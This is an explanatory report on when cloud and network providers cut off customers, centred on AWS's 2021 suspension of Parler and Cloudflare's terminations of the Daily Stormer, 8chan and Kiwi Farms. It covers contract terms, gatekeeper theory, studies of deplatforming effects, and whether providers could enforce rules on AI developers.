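# Cloud providers cutting off customers, and whether they can enforce rules on AI developers

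## Cloud providers, AI developers and what it means to be cut off

A cloud provider is a company that rents out computing power, storage and hosting from its own data centres. The largest, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, are called hyperscalers. Newer firms that mainly rent out AI chips are called neoclouds. Both sell to AI developers, the organisations that train AI models. Most AI developers rent at least part of their computing power.

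Since 2010, companies that provide hosting, cloud computing or AI services have cut off a publisher of leaked documents, a social network, a military unit and users of AI models whom the companies linked to foreign states. Some of these companies were applying their own rules, and some were under pressure from officials. Researchers and lawmakers have since proposed that cloud providers use the same power to enforce rules on AI developers, which raises the question of whether the providers could do so, and on whose authority.

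### What an AI developer rents

Cloud providers rent out compute, which is processing power, mostly from specialised chips. The compute behind leading AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years, according to *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024). Training an advanced model now takes tens of thousands of chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers often rent because few companies can pay for all that up front and large data centres benefit from economies of scale. Some firms run their own data centres, and others use several providers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*.

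AI developers rent chips both to train models and to run them. Training often takes weeks or months, and the data usually sits close to the chips. Running a finished model means answering customers' requests around the clock, so traffic flows in and out constantly. A data-centre operator can get a fair idea of which is happening from the traffic and the pattern of chip use, without reading the developer's data. A developer that loses its training chips loses time, but it keeps its progress if it has saved a copy of the half-trained model somewhere it can still reach. If it loses the chips that run its model and has no spare capacity elsewhere, its customers notice within minutes.

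A cloud provider can also resell access to a finished model that another company trained. This makes it an AI provider, meaning a company that gives customers access to a model, whether or not it trained it. A developer that is cut off loses a sales channel, but its model may stay on sale elsewhere. AWS may bar a seller from its online marketplace "for any or no reason" on 30 days' written notice. The seller must then keep serving existing subscribers for at least 90 days, although AWS may end those subscribers' access as soon as it bars the seller.

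Losing access to a finished AI model is easily confused with losing access to the computing power used to train one. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to govern AI through cloud providers, because shutting a user out of a finished model does not stop anybody from training one.

### The layers of service

An AI company, like any online business, depends on several suppliers at once, and each can withdraw separately.

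| Layer | What the customer gets | What its loss does |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors to install in its own or a partner's data centre | The customer cannot expand, but chips it already owns keep working |
| Data centre | Space, power and cooling, often with the chips included | Training and running stop at that site |
| Hosting | Servers and storage for a website, app or database | The service goes offline until another host takes it |
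| Protection against attacks | A network that absorbs floods of fake traffic | The site stays up until somebody attacks it |
| Model access | Answers from a finished AI model, over the internet | Products built on the model stop until the customer substitutes another |
| App store | Distribution to phones | New users cannot install the app, though a website still works |
| Payments | Card processing and transfers | Income dries up while the service stays online |

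People who study these layers disagree about which of them can silence a customer. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2022), a US digital-rights group, ranked them by how hard it is for a customer to find a realistic alternative, and put payment processors and app stores near the top. It placed protection against attacks, and the related networks that speed up delivery, much lower, because a customer dropped by one such service can almost always find another. Goodman (2024), in *A Principled Approach to Infrastructure Moderation*, gives protection more weight, since controversial websites attract the most attacks and so need it most. Both can be right, because EFF was describing the typical customer and allowed that the answer may change with the customer's resources.

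Payment services look like the hardest layer to replace, but a determined customer can sometimes work around losing them. After PayPal and Stripe dropped the social network Gab in 2018, Gab turned to cryptocurrency. The exchange Coinbase then removed its account too, and Gab eventually built its own payment processor, as Goodman recounts.

EFF's ranking does not include chips or AI models, and applying its test to them gives mixed results. Someone who buys access to a model can often switch to a rival's, though this takes a large organisation months. The US Department of War had a dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 over military use of Claude, and by mid-June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models (Fortune, 2026). To switch cloud providers in the middle of a training run, a developer has to find thousands of free chips in one place, and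 few companies can offer them.

### Suspension, termination and the acceptable use policy

A cut-off may be a suspension, which is temporary, or a termination, which is final. The June 2026 version of AWS's standard customer agreement lets AWS suspend all or part of a customer's service "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that the customer's use is a security risk, could harm other customers' systems, could be fraudulent, or could expose AWS or anyone else to liability. The last ground is broad because it can apply even if nobody has sued. AWS may also suspend a customer for material breach of the contract, unpaid bills or insolvency. The customer still owes the fees that AWS bills during the suspension.

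AWS may terminate a customer's agreement without cause if it gives 30 days' notice. It may terminate immediately if the problem that led to a suspension cannot be fixed, if the customer has not fixed it within 30 days, or "to comply with the law or requests of governmental entities". AWS promises twelve months' notice before it withdraws an important function from customers generally.

What happens to a customer's data depends on how its agreement with AWS ends. After an ordinary termination, a customer that has paid its bills gets 30 days to retrieve its files. AWS does not promise this to customers it terminates for cause or at a government's request. For an AI developer whose only copy of a model is stored on AWS's machines, losing the model could be worse than losing access to the chips. The agreement also rules out claims for lost profits and caps most damages at a year's fees. Its suspension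 and termination clauses require notice, but they don't require detailed reasons or provide an appeal process.

Large customers can negotiate instead of accepting these standard terms. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, SpaceX's prospectus records a contract to supply data-centre capacity at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, which either side can cancel. Your AI Reference (2026), citing CNBC's reading of the prospectus, names Anthropic as the customer and gives the notice period as 90 days. If that is right, one of the best-funded AI developers in the world has secured three months' notice, compared with one month for an ordinary AWS customer.

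A cloud contract's acceptable use policy lists forbidden uses. AWS's one-page policy, dated July 2021, bans six things: illegal or fraudulent activity, violating the rights of others, threatening or promoting serious harm such as violence or terrorism, child sexual exploitation, breaking into or disrupting computer systems, and spam. AWS may investigate a suspected violation and remove or disable the offending content or resource. It may also consider how able and willing the customer is to police its own users. None of the bans is specifically about training AI models.

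Short lists leave much to the supplier's judgement. Goodman points out that AWS never defines "serious harm", and quotes an Oracle policy against promoting "unwelcome or unsociable activities", which could cover a wide range of online content. AWS can also change its policy by posting a new version on its website. Disputes don't always lead straight to a cut-off. Under earlier service terms, AWS agreed to notify the customer of prohibited content and could ask for its removal.

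### Where a cut-off comes from

Sometimes a supplier cuts off a customer because it decides that the customer has broken its acceptable use policy. Sometimes it obeys a legal order from a court, a legislature or an agency. Protect the Stack, a joint statement by civil-society groups against policing by infrastructure companies, cites a case in Argentina where a court ordered a payment processor to block payments to Uber, and Uber lost the service overnight. Sometimes officials apply informal pressure, by asking, criticising or threatening, and the supplier drops the customer without any order.

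In practice the three overlap. A supplier under pressure can cite its own policy as the reason, and one worried about the law can go further than the law requires. Protect the Stack attributes AWS's blocking of users in Iran to an overbroad application of US sanctions. State ownership makes the three even harder to separate. Goodman describes how state-owned telecommunications companies in Vietnam took Facebook's local servers offline until Facebook agreed to censor more "anti-state" content. The AWS agreement puts "the law" and government "requests" in a single clause, so AWS may terminate a customer immediately over a request that has no legal force.

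Who is behind a cut-off matters because, in the United States, constitutional rights to free speech and due process (known rules, notice, reasons, a hearing and an independent appeal) bind governments, not companies. If AWS drops a customer under AWS's own policy, the customer must rely mostly on its contract. If the customer loses service because of a government order, it can challenge the order. If it suspects informal government pressure, it has to show that officials coerced the provider rather than persuaded it. Constitutional limits would also apply if the government required cloud providers to oversee their customers. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) examines the free-speech and search-and-seizure problems that arise when a government makes compute suppliers open up their customers' encrypted data.

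### Kraakman's gatekeepers

The idea of using a supplier to police its customer is much older than cloud computing. The best-known analysis is *Gatekeepers*, by the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986). Kraakman defines a gatekeeper as a private party that can disrupt misconduct by withholding its cooperation from the wrongdoer, and gatekeeper liability as the penalty the law imposes if it fails to do so. The classic example of a gatekeeper is an accountant who refuses to sign off false accounts. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) lists Kraakman's four conditions for imposing such a duty and applies them to the internet.

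**Direct penalties fail.** If the police can find and fine the wrongdoer, nobody else needs to be involved. But someone who posts a libel anonymously and has no money to pay damages has little to fear from a court.

**Private incentives to intervene are too weak.** Banks turn away borrowers who will not repay out of self-interest, but they earn fees on money launderers' deposits, so it takes a law to make them turn launderers away. Huang, in a University of Chicago dissertation on law enforcement, cites the British bank HSBC, which paid an $85 million fine for inadequate monitoring.

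**The gatekeeper can and will stop the misconduct, whatever the wrongdoer's alternatives.** A barman who refuses to serve a drunk achieves little if the bar next door will serve him, but a pharmacist who refuses to supply a drug without a prescription achieves more, because every other pharmacist must refuse too. The gatekeeper must also be willing to act. US law enlists employers to check the immigration status of the people they hire, which *Private Monitoring of Gatekeepers* describes as a chronic failure.

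**The law can get the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at reasonable cost.** An airline can check a passport in seconds, but the operator of a busy message board cannot check whether every post is true.

On cost, large cloud providers look like good candidates to enforce rules on AI developers. The technology blog Interconnected argued in 2023 that only a handful of them matter, and that they already know how to meet heavy regulatory demands because they serve banks. But they can check only some of what customers do. Kraakman distinguished whistleblowers, who report misconduct, from bouncers, who turn people away on simple grounds, and from chaperones, who know a client well enough to supervise it. A cloud provider can act as a bouncer but would struggle as a chaperone. It can see bills and chip use, but Heim and colleagues concede in *Governing Through the Cloud* that it cannot currently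 verify what data a customer trained on, or which safety tests the customer ran, without direct access to the customer's code and data.

The condition about alternatives is harder to settle in general because it depends on the customer. A small website may find a new host in days, but a developer that needs a very large cluster may not be able to move that quickly unless it owns one.

Kraakman also considered the harm to innocent third parties, which can be large. Banks that fear money-laundering fines sometimes leave whole countries. Huang mentions withdrawals from the Caribbean, where honest customers lost their banks along with dishonest ones. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, objects that accounts in Kraakman's tradition treat the people subject to gatekeepers as sources of misconduct and pay little attention to their rights. A gatekeeper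 could meet all four conditions and still shut out the wrong person, who would have nowhere to complain.

### Questions for each case

Kraakman's conditions and Laidlaw's objection lead to five questions to ask of any cut-off:

- Who decided? The company that flips the switch may be acting for a court, or for an official who never signed anything.
- Under what rule? It may be a clause in the acceptable use policy, a statute, or the supplier's right to end the contract without a reason.
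- What notice did the customer get, and could it appeal? Protect the Stack holds that meaningful notice and appeal are rarely possible at this level, partly because infrastructure companies often have no direct relationship with the people whose speech disappears. That is less of an excuse where the target is the supplier's own paying customer, as an AI developer usually is.
- Could the customer move? The answer should include how long the move took and what the customer lost on the way.
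- What did the cut-off achieve? The conduct may have stopped, or carried on with another supplier, and bystanders may have lost service too.

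## Amazon Web Services drops Parler, 2021

Parler was a social network for short public posts, similar to Twitter and popular with American conservatives. It signed up with AWS on 12 June 2018 and accepted the standard customer agreement. In January 2021 AWS cut it off over posts that encouraged violence. Parler sued, and the lawsuit put the contract, the warnings and most of the dates on the public record.

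Parler promised its users light moderation and said in its guidelines that it preferred to keep removals "to the absolute minimum". It reviewed posts only after publication, when trained "jurors" voted on whether to remove them. Parler's chief executive swore in *Declaration of John Matze, Jr. in Support of Parler's Motion* (Matze, 2021) that AWS had known about this system from the start and had never objected to it before 8 January 2021.

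### From the first warning to the shutdown

On 17 November 2020 AWS sent Parler two violent posts and asked whether they broke Parler's own rules. Two days later Parler replied that it had referred one for investigation. Over the next seven weeks AWS reported more than 100 further posts, according to its court brief (Amazon Web Services, 2021). They included calls to hang officials, shoot police officers and form militias before Joe Biden's inauguration on 20 January. AWS said that Parler removed such posts slowly and sometimes needed several reminders. In its suspension notice of 9 January, AWS put the number of examples at 98. It kept reporting posts until 10 January, which may explain the higher figure in the brief.

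AWS was also trying to sell Parler more services. Matze said it offered start-up finance in September and held sales talks in November and December about Amazon's own database and other products. Using these products would have made it harder for Parler to move to another provider. On 16 December an AWS technical manager wrote to Parler about the abuse reports and assured it that AWS was "definitely in this journey with you".

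On 6 January, supporters of President Donald Trump, who had lost the election, stormed the US Capitol. Five people died. That day, AWS forwarded Parler a general complaint about content. After Parler described its procedures, AWS told it to consider the matter "resolved", according to Parler's reply brief (Parler, 2021).

Twitter banned Trump on 8 January, and new users joined Parler in large numbers, many expecting Trump to follow. Parler's software failed for seven hours, and about 26,000 reports of potentially violent posts piled up. Apple removed Parler's app on 9 January. Parler's *Complaint* (2021), which opened a second lawsuit in March, dates Google's removal of the app to 8 January, but AWS's brief dates both removals to 9 January.

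AWS told Parler's executives on 8 and 9 January that their moderation was failing. The executives proposed extra steps, which AWS thought relied almost entirely on volunteers. At 5:19 pm Seattle time on 9 January, AWS emailed Parler that it would suspend the account at 11:59 pm the next day, a little under 31 hours later. AWS wrote that Parler had no effective way of complying with its terms and that the posts posed "a very real risk to public safety". It promised to preserve Parler's data and help move it elsewhere. Parler first accused AWS of leaking the email to the press before sending it, but Parler had misread a time stamp and corrected the time in its second lawsuit.

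In a last call on Sunday night, Matze offered to start screening posts before publication and said Parler might buy Amazon's AI software to do it. By his account, the AWS team replied that the decision was final. AWS switched Parler off overnight on 10–11 January. O'Brien (2021) reported in *Amazon doesn't have to restore Parler web service, judge says* that people who had already installed the app could keep using it after Google and Apple removed it from their app stores. When AWS withdrew hosting, the app and the website stopped working for everyone.

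AWS made its own decision to drop Parler. Parler did not allege in its federal complaint that any official had asked for the cut-off, whereas politicians had pressed Amazon before it dropped WikiLeaks in 2010. Parler did point to pressure from inside Amazon, where a group of employees had publicly demanded the cut-off on 9 January.

### Thirty days or none

Parler's complaint, dated 10 January, asked a federal court in Seattle to stop a shutdown due "at the end of today". Its lawyers filed it on the 11th, when the site was already offline. Judge Barbara Rothstein heard both sides by video on 14 January and ruled on the 21st. Parler wanted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have made AWS restore service until the case ended. To get one, it had to show that it would probably win, that it would probably suffer harm money could not repair, and that the balance of hardship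 and the public interest both favoured an order. Courts in that part of the country will also accept "serious questions" about the merits, instead of a probable win, if the hardship falls much more heavily on the party asking.

Parler's *Verified Complaint* (2021) based its contract claim on section 7.2(b)(i) of the customer agreement, which let either party terminate for a material breach that the other had not cured within 30 days of receiving notice. Parler said that AWS had never told it of a breach before 9 January and had then given it only hours to cure the alleged breach.

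Rothstein pointed to the clause that came next. Her reasoning in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021) runs through four provisions:

- Section 4.2 made Parler responsible for ensuring that its users' posts complied with AWS's policies.
- The acceptable use policy of the time banned harmful and offensive material, including anything "otherwise objectionable".
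- Section 6 let AWS suspend a customer "immediately upon notice" for several reasons, one of which was a breach of the agreement.
- Section 7.2(b)(ii) let AWS terminate immediately, with no time to put things right, whenever it had the right to suspend.

Parler did not deny that some posts on its site broke the policy. That breach gave AWS the right to suspend Parler, which also allowed AWS to terminate without waiting 30 days.

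On this reading, the 30-day period gave customers almost no protection, since any breach that triggered the period also allowed AWS to ignore it. The period still protected AWS, because a customer that wanted to leave over a breach by AWS first had to give AWS 30 days to fix the problem.

The two sides also disagreed about whether AWS had suspended Parler's account or terminated it. AWS insisted that it had only suspended the account. Parler replied that a supplier does not offer to help move a customer's data out for a temporary pause, and that in the Sunday call AWS had ruled out any return. Parler's description fits the facts better, but Rothstein held that the distinction made no difference at this stage, because AWS could take either step in the same circumstances.

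AWS's 2026 agreement normally gives a suspended customer 30 days before termination, but that would not have kept Parler online, because AWS can still suspend service immediately.

### The conspiracy and interference claims

Parler brought its antitrust claim under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US law against agreements that restrain trade. It argued that AWS had removed it to protect Twitter, which had signed a large hosting deal with AWS in December 2020 and stood to lose users if Trump moved to Parler. It also complained that AWS treated the two companies unequally, having done nothing when "Hang Mike Pence", a threat against the vice-president, trended on Twitter on 8 January with more than 14,000 tweets.

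An AWS executive swore that, as far as they knew, AWS and Twitter had never discussed Parler. The executive added that Twitter's main feed did not yet run on AWS, so AWS had no feed to suspend. Twitter did already use AWS storage and computing for images, videos and advertising, according to an Amazon press release that Parler quoted. Rothstein called Parler's evidence "dwindlingly slight". Even clear favouritism would not have been enough, because section 1 requires an agreement between two parties and Parler had no evidence of one.

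The third claim was that AWS had deliberately interfered with Parler's business. Under Washington state law, Parler had to show that AWS had an improper purpose or used improper means, and a company that exercises its contractual rights in good faith does not act improperly. Because Rothstein had found that AWS probably had the right to act, this claim had little support.

Parler told the court that it faced extinction, but AWS quoted Matze telling users on 9 January to expect less than 12 hours of downtime. Parler also conceded that damages could make up for much of its loss. Rothstein made no finding on whether the company would fail, but she thought the concession weakened its case. She was firmer on the public interest, reasoning that restoring service before Parler had better moderation would bring back the same violent material.

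### What the judge left undecided

Rothstein refused the injunction but did not dismiss the lawsuit. Neither side had yet been able to demand documents from the other, and she ruled only on what Parler had shown so far. She noted Parler's argument that AWS had seemed content with how Parler moderated its content, but did not analyse whether the reassurances in December and early January limited AWS's right to act.

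She didn't rule on AWS's broadest defence either. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services that remove objectionable material in good faith, and AWS argued that this protection barred the antitrust and interference claims. Parler answered that AWS had removed an entire network, including millions of accounts that had broken no rule. Public Citizen's *District Court Denies Request for Injunction Compelling Amazon to Host Parler* calls AWS's argument disturbing, because a company that removed content to harm a competitor could use it to escape antitrust law.

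The ruling also did not establish what part Parler played in the attack on the Capitol. AWS, relying on press reports, asserted that people had used the site to organise the attack. Matze replied that, as far as he knew, none of the people the media had reported as arrested had a Parler account. Rothstein cited the riot when she weighed the public interest. *Court denies Parler request for injunction against Amazon Web Services*, a post on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, objected that she had mentioned no evidence that activity on Parler caused it.

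### Five weeks offline

Matze had expected to find a new host quickly, but other suppliers also left. Stripe stopped processing Parler's card payments. ScyllaDB, which supported its database software, gave 30 days' notice, as Parler had wanted AWS to do. Slack closed the chat service that Parler used to coordinate its nearly 600 jurors, which made it harder for Parler to do the moderation that AWS had found inadequate. Matze blamed these departures on AWS's publicised accusations. That is plausible for Slack, which he said cited AWS's decision, but ScyllaDB also referred to the media's accusations.

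On the day of the ruling, Parler had only a bare-bones website, run through a Russian-owned service, according to Rosenblatt (2021) in *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back*. It returned in mid-February with a smaller host, SkySilk, after at least six large providers had reportedly turned it down, according to PYMNTS's *Parler drops antitrust suit against Amazon*. The move took about five weeks, and Parler said many of its users went to other networks in the meantime.

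Those five weeks included the inauguration on 20 January, so Parler's network was down that day. AWS had told the court that it wanted to stop people using its servers to plan violence against the transfer of power. No one knows whether cutting Parler off prevented any violence, because anyone planning it could have used another service.

On 2 March Parler withdrew its federal lawsuit and filed a new one in a Washington state court, with 15 counts and no federal claims. It now accused Amazon of defamation, bad faith and secretly selling Parler users' data. Amazon called the new claims meritless, according to TechRadar's *Parler drops lawsuit against AWS, then sues them again*. The change of court may have been tactical. Lawyers generally consider state judges friendlier to plaintiffs, as the law professor Eric Goldman noted in *Catching Up on the Parler v. AWS Dispute* (2021).

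Amazon moved the new case to federal court the next day, minutes before Parler served it with the papers. The case could stay there only if the two companies were citizens of different states. In *Parler LLC v. Amazon Web Services Inc* (2021), Rothstein, of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, traced Parler's ownership to a trust with a Delaware trustee and found that both companies were citizens of Delaware. She sent the case back to state court on 30 September, more than eight months after the cut-off. Her order settled only which court would hear the dispute.

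Parler's app was still missing from the Apple and Google stores in March 2021, according to The Hill's *Parler drops federal lawsuit against Amazon, files in state court*. By August 2023 the platform was inactive, as Albarazi (2023) reported in *Parler Social Media App Escapes TM Suit Over 'P' Logo*. AWS's decision cannot fully explain this, since Parler had found another host and come back online two and a half years earlier.

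### Enforcing a contract, or closing every door at once

Parler had agreed to AWS's terms and advertised a style of moderation that made breaches likely. AWS reported violent posts to Parler for weeks and explained in writing its decision to drop the company. Goldman calls the argument that a platform wrongly removed a customer "always a long shot", and Parler's case was weaker still because it did not deny a breach.

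Critics of the cut-off have a stronger case about the procedure than about the contract. AWS had warned Parler about individual posts since November, but its brief mentions no threat to the account before 9 January. A deadline in December would have given Parler a fair chance to fix its system. After 6 January AWS had a good reason to hurry, because a 30-day wait would have ended well after the inauguration. But only AWS staff could reconsider the decision, and the first independent ruling came ten days after service had stopped.

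Google, Apple and AWS all acted within about two days. The court record contains no evidence that they coordinated, and the same riot could have prompted all three. The effect on Parler was much the same as if they had coordinated. A commentator interviewed by Reason (2021) doubted the antitrust claim but worried about a market in which Amazon had few competitors and a customer it dropped would struggle to find another host. *Parler's suit against Amazon*, a post on a law journal's website, raises a different worry in its subtitle, which asks whether public safety should depend on Amazon enforcing a private contract. AWS had no duty to act and could have left Parler online.

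### What the ruling means for other customers

Other courts do not have to follow a preliminary ruling by a single trial judge, but they may find Rothstein's reading of the contract persuasive where a supplier's terms are similar. She confirmed that Parler had no First Amendment rights against AWS. Her ruling doesn't cover a cut-off that government officials demanded, or one where a customer can prove that its supplier made a deal with the customer's competitor. A large AI developer may have negotiated a notice period that its supplier cannot skip.

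The case was probably easier than a dispute over AI training would be. Parler's posts were public, AWS could copy them into its court filings, and Parler accepted that some of them broke the rules. An AI developer accused of training a dangerous model could deny the breach, and the evidence would be in code and data that its cloud provider normally cannot see. Section 6 allowed AWS to act once AWS itself determined that a customer was in breach. Because of Parler's admission, Rothstein never had to decide how good AWS's grounds for finding a breach must be.

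## Cloudflare drops three websites, and what studies of cut-offs found

AWS could take Parler offline because Parler ran on AWS's servers. Cloudflare, an American network company, did not host the Daily Stormer, 8chan or Kiwi Farms, but each went offline for a time after Cloudflare dropped it.

Cloudflare's network sits between a website and its visitors. It answers some requests from temporary copies, which makes the site faster, and passes the rest to the site's own server. It also filters out attacks and hides the server's address from attackers. The usual attack is a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, a flood of requests from many machines at once. Anyone can hire one for as little as $10, according to *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023). A site that loses its protection keeps its server and files, but its owner must find another protection company or leave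 the server exposed.

Cloudflare's *Out of the Clouds and into the weeds* explains that the company normally forwards complaints about a site to the site's host, because Cloudflare cannot remove material it does not host. In *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer*, its chief executive, Matthew Prince, admitted in 2017 that this argument was becoming less convincing. Attacks had grown so large that a site that upset anyone would go offline without a network like Cloudflare's protecting it. Hackers had asked Cloudflare to stop protecting the Daily Stormer so that they could attack it.

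### The Daily Stormer and 8chan

Cloudflare, GoDaddy, Google and others dropped the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi website, in August 2017, after a far-right rally in Virginia. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, wrote that the tipping point for Cloudflare was a claim by the site's team that the company secretly shared their ideology. Cloudflare's terms let it terminate a customer at its sole discretion, and it immediately terminated the site and blocked it from signing up again. Prince mentioned no warning or appeal.

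Until then Cloudflare had followed the law and stayed neutral about content. Since 2013 its transparency reports had stated that it had never terminated a customer because of political pressure. New America's *Toeing the Line Between Censorship and Content Moderation* (2017) quotes an email in which Prince told his staff that the people behind the site were offensive and "I'd had enough". Fortune (2017) reported that he also called the decision arbitrary and acknowledged that he held too much power over what stayed online. In his public post he argued that due process means knowing in advance which rules a system will follow. His decision failed that test because no published rule forbade customers to claim that Cloudflare agreed with them.

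Two years later Cloudflare dropped 8chan, a largely unmoderated message board. The man suspected of a mass shooting in El Paso, Texas, appeared to have posted a statement there just before the attack. Suspects in two earlier attacks, in New Zealand and California, had also used the board. In *Terminating Service for 8Chan*, Prince announced that service would end at midnight that day. He conceded that 8chan might not have broken the letter of the law, but said that Cloudflare would not serve platforms that were "lawless by design" and had directly inspired tragedies.

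Other customers could at least compare themselves with that standard, though Prince announced it in the same post in which he applied it. He still maintained that Cloudflare lacked the political legitimacy to judge content, and he expected little to come of the decision. The Daily Stormer had quickly returned through a competitor that advertised its refusal to respond to legal process, and the site boasted of having more readers than ever. 8chan's successor, 8kun, found protection from a little-known company called VanwaTech, according to *No Calm in The Storm* (2021).

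### Three days between policy and exception

On 31 August 2022 Cloudflare published its most detailed policy on cut-offs, *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach*, by Prince and Starzak. The company would remove harmful content it hosted itself, but would treat protection against attacks as a utility. Prince and Starzak argued that a telephone company does not disconnect people for saying racist things, and that a fire brigade does not ask whether a householder is a good person. Cloudflare would withdraw protection from customers under sanctions and from content illegal in the United States, and would follow court orders in the countries where they applied. Otherwise it would not cut customers off over what they published.

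Prince and Starzak also said that after the first two cut-offs, authoritarian governments stepped up their demands that Cloudflare drop human rights organisations, often quoting the company's own justifications. Prince and Starzak concluded that Cloudflare should not hold the power to terminate protection. The ADL, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and extremism, rejects this view of the company as a neutral utility and contrasts it with AWS's explicit prohibitions.

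On 3 September Cloudflare dropped Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members organised harassment, often of transgender or disabled people. In early August a member had falsely reported to Canadian police that the activist Clara Sorrenti had committed murders, which brought armed officers to her home. On 22 August Sorrenti began a public campaign to make Cloudflare drop the forum. Cloudflare said in *Blocking Kiwifarms* (2022) that threats on the site had escalated over the previous 48 hours into an "immediate threat to human life" and that the police were moving too slowly. It denied acting directly because of the campaign, but said the campaign had made the forum's users more aggressive.

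Cloudflare gave a stronger reason than in either earlier case, but the decision was also the hardest to reconcile with its stated policy, which had no exception for emergencies. The company insisted that the policy still stood and that the decision should not be treated as a precedent. It said it should have waited for legal process over the Daily Stormer and 8chan. It called the decision "dangerous" and asked for a mechanism that would let infrastructure companies work quickly with legal authorities in an emergency. Without one, Cloudflare both judged the emergency and carried out the cut-off, and the forum had nobody independent to appeal to.

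### Kiwi Farms loses half its activity

Vu and colleagues had been collecting Kiwi Farms posts for years when the campaign began. Their data covered 10.1 million posts by 59,200 users from 2013 to the end of 2022, along with 525,000 messages from the forum's Telegram channels, posts from its main rival and estimates of web traffic. They compared activity before and after 3 September. They had no comparison group of similar forums, but Kiwi Farms had been growing steadily until the disruption, so a sharp fall is unlikely to be a coincidence.

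After Cloudflare dropped the forum, worldwide searches for it rose sevenfold. Activity on the forum fell by only about 20%, because it stayed online at a Russian address, protected by another company, DDoS-Guard. DDoS-Guard dropped it two days later, and other companies followed. By 18 September every version of the site was down, including the one on the dark web, and activity stayed at zero for a week. The forum returned on 27 September, 24 days after Cloudflare's decision. Zayo, one of about 15 companies that run the internet's main long-distance networks, blocked it on 23 October. The forum came back a week later and was mostly stable until the end of the year.

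Posts, active users and traffic ended up at about half their earlier levels. About 87% of casual users left, but half of the core members, who had written most of the posts, stayed. Nearly 1,500 newcomers joined, and for the first two weeks their posts were more than twice as toxic as usual. Users moved to Telegram while the forum was down and returned when it came back, with no significant shift to the rival forum.

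Vu and colleagues judge that the campaign failed in its aim of shutting the forum down. They attribute this largely to the operator, who had full control of the data, switched suppliers repeatedly, built his own protection against attacks and eventually hosted the forum through a company he had founded. He had also denounced crimes committed by members, which made a criminal case against him harder. The campaigners lost interest within weeks. Vu and colleagues doubt that a government could do better through the legal process that Prince preferred, because obtaining court orders against one supplier after another would take months per round instead of hours.

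Halving a harassment forum's activity is still a considerable effect. But Vu and colleagues had no data on offline harassment, so they could not tell whether the cut-off protected the people whose safety Cloudflare had cited. The sequence also shows that even a supplier as large as Cloudflare could do little alone. Advance notice also made it easier for the forum to stay online. In 2021 the company that registered the forum's web address had given it 14 days to find a replacement, and the forum moved without disruption.

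### Where Parler's users went

Counting posts on one site misses people who read without posting and people who leave for another site. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) avoided both problems by using browsing records from Nielsen, a research company that pays people to let it track their devices. The study's two panels covered 76,677 desktop users and 36,028 mobile users in the United States.

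The researchers matched 344 people who had spent more than three minutes on Parler in December 2020 with 652 people who had spent less time than that there but had used other fringe sites, such as Gab and Rumble. They matched the groups by demographics and past activity, and compared how each group's browsing changed between December and the weeks after AWS cut Parler off. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups' browsing would have changed in the same way if Parler had stayed online.

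| Change in the chance of a daily visit, relative to the comparison group | Desktop | Mobile |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | down 7.4 percentage points | down 17.6 points |
| Other fringe sites | up 10.9 points | up 15.9 points |
| All fringe sites, including Parler | no significant change | no significant change |

Parler's users had replaced it with other fringe sites. The study included only 344 of them, so it could have missed a modest fall in their total visits to such sites, and it covered about six weeks of unusual political unrest. It also measured visits, whereas AWS had cut Parler off over violent posts. Even so, it is good evidence that closing one site does not make its audience give up that kind of material.

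Police shutdowns have had similarly short effects. From December 2022, the FBI and its partners seized the web addresses of services that sell DDoS attacks, 49 in a first wave and 13 in a second. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that over half of the first-wave sites came back, within a median of one day. The returning sites lost 80–90% of their visitors, but customers could go elsewhere. The first wave cut attacks worldwide by 20–40%, for six weeks at most, and the second had little effect.

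### Cut-offs with longer effects

Parler tightened its rules to get back online, and users of Apple devices could no longer see objectionable content. Kumarswamy, Singhal and Nilizadeh (2023), in *Causal Insights into Parler's Content Moderation Shift*, studied 17 million posts that 432,000 returning users wrote over about 11 months. They scored the posts with software that detects toxic language and used a sample of Twitter posts for comparison.

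Before the cut-off, Parler's average toxicity score was 0.106 higher than Twitter's. Afterwards the gap narrowed by 0.081, or about three-quarters. For threats, the kind of post closest to AWS's complaint, the gap narrowed by only about a quarter. The study did not track people who had left Parler, so some of the toxicity may have moved with them. But it suggests that a cut-off can change a customer's conduct for months if the customer wants to return and must meet conditions to do so. Kiwi Farms' operator, by contrast, tried to stop relying on the suppliers that had dropped him.

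Bans on individuals have also had lasting effects. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2024) examined 165 bans of 101 people, using people banned later as the comparison group. Twelve months after a ban, Google searches for the person were 63% lower than they would otherwise have been, and views of their Wikipedia page were 43% lower. Both temporary and permanent bans reduced attention.

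*Disrupting hate* (Thomas and Wahedi, 2023) studied six occasions when Facebook removed several hundred core members of hate groups at once. The groups' audiences had seen an average of 4.9 hateful items a day, and the removals cut this by nearly half an item. The members' closest followers saw and posted more hate at first, but this faded within two months. Both authors worked for Facebook's owner, Meta, and measured only what happened on Facebook.

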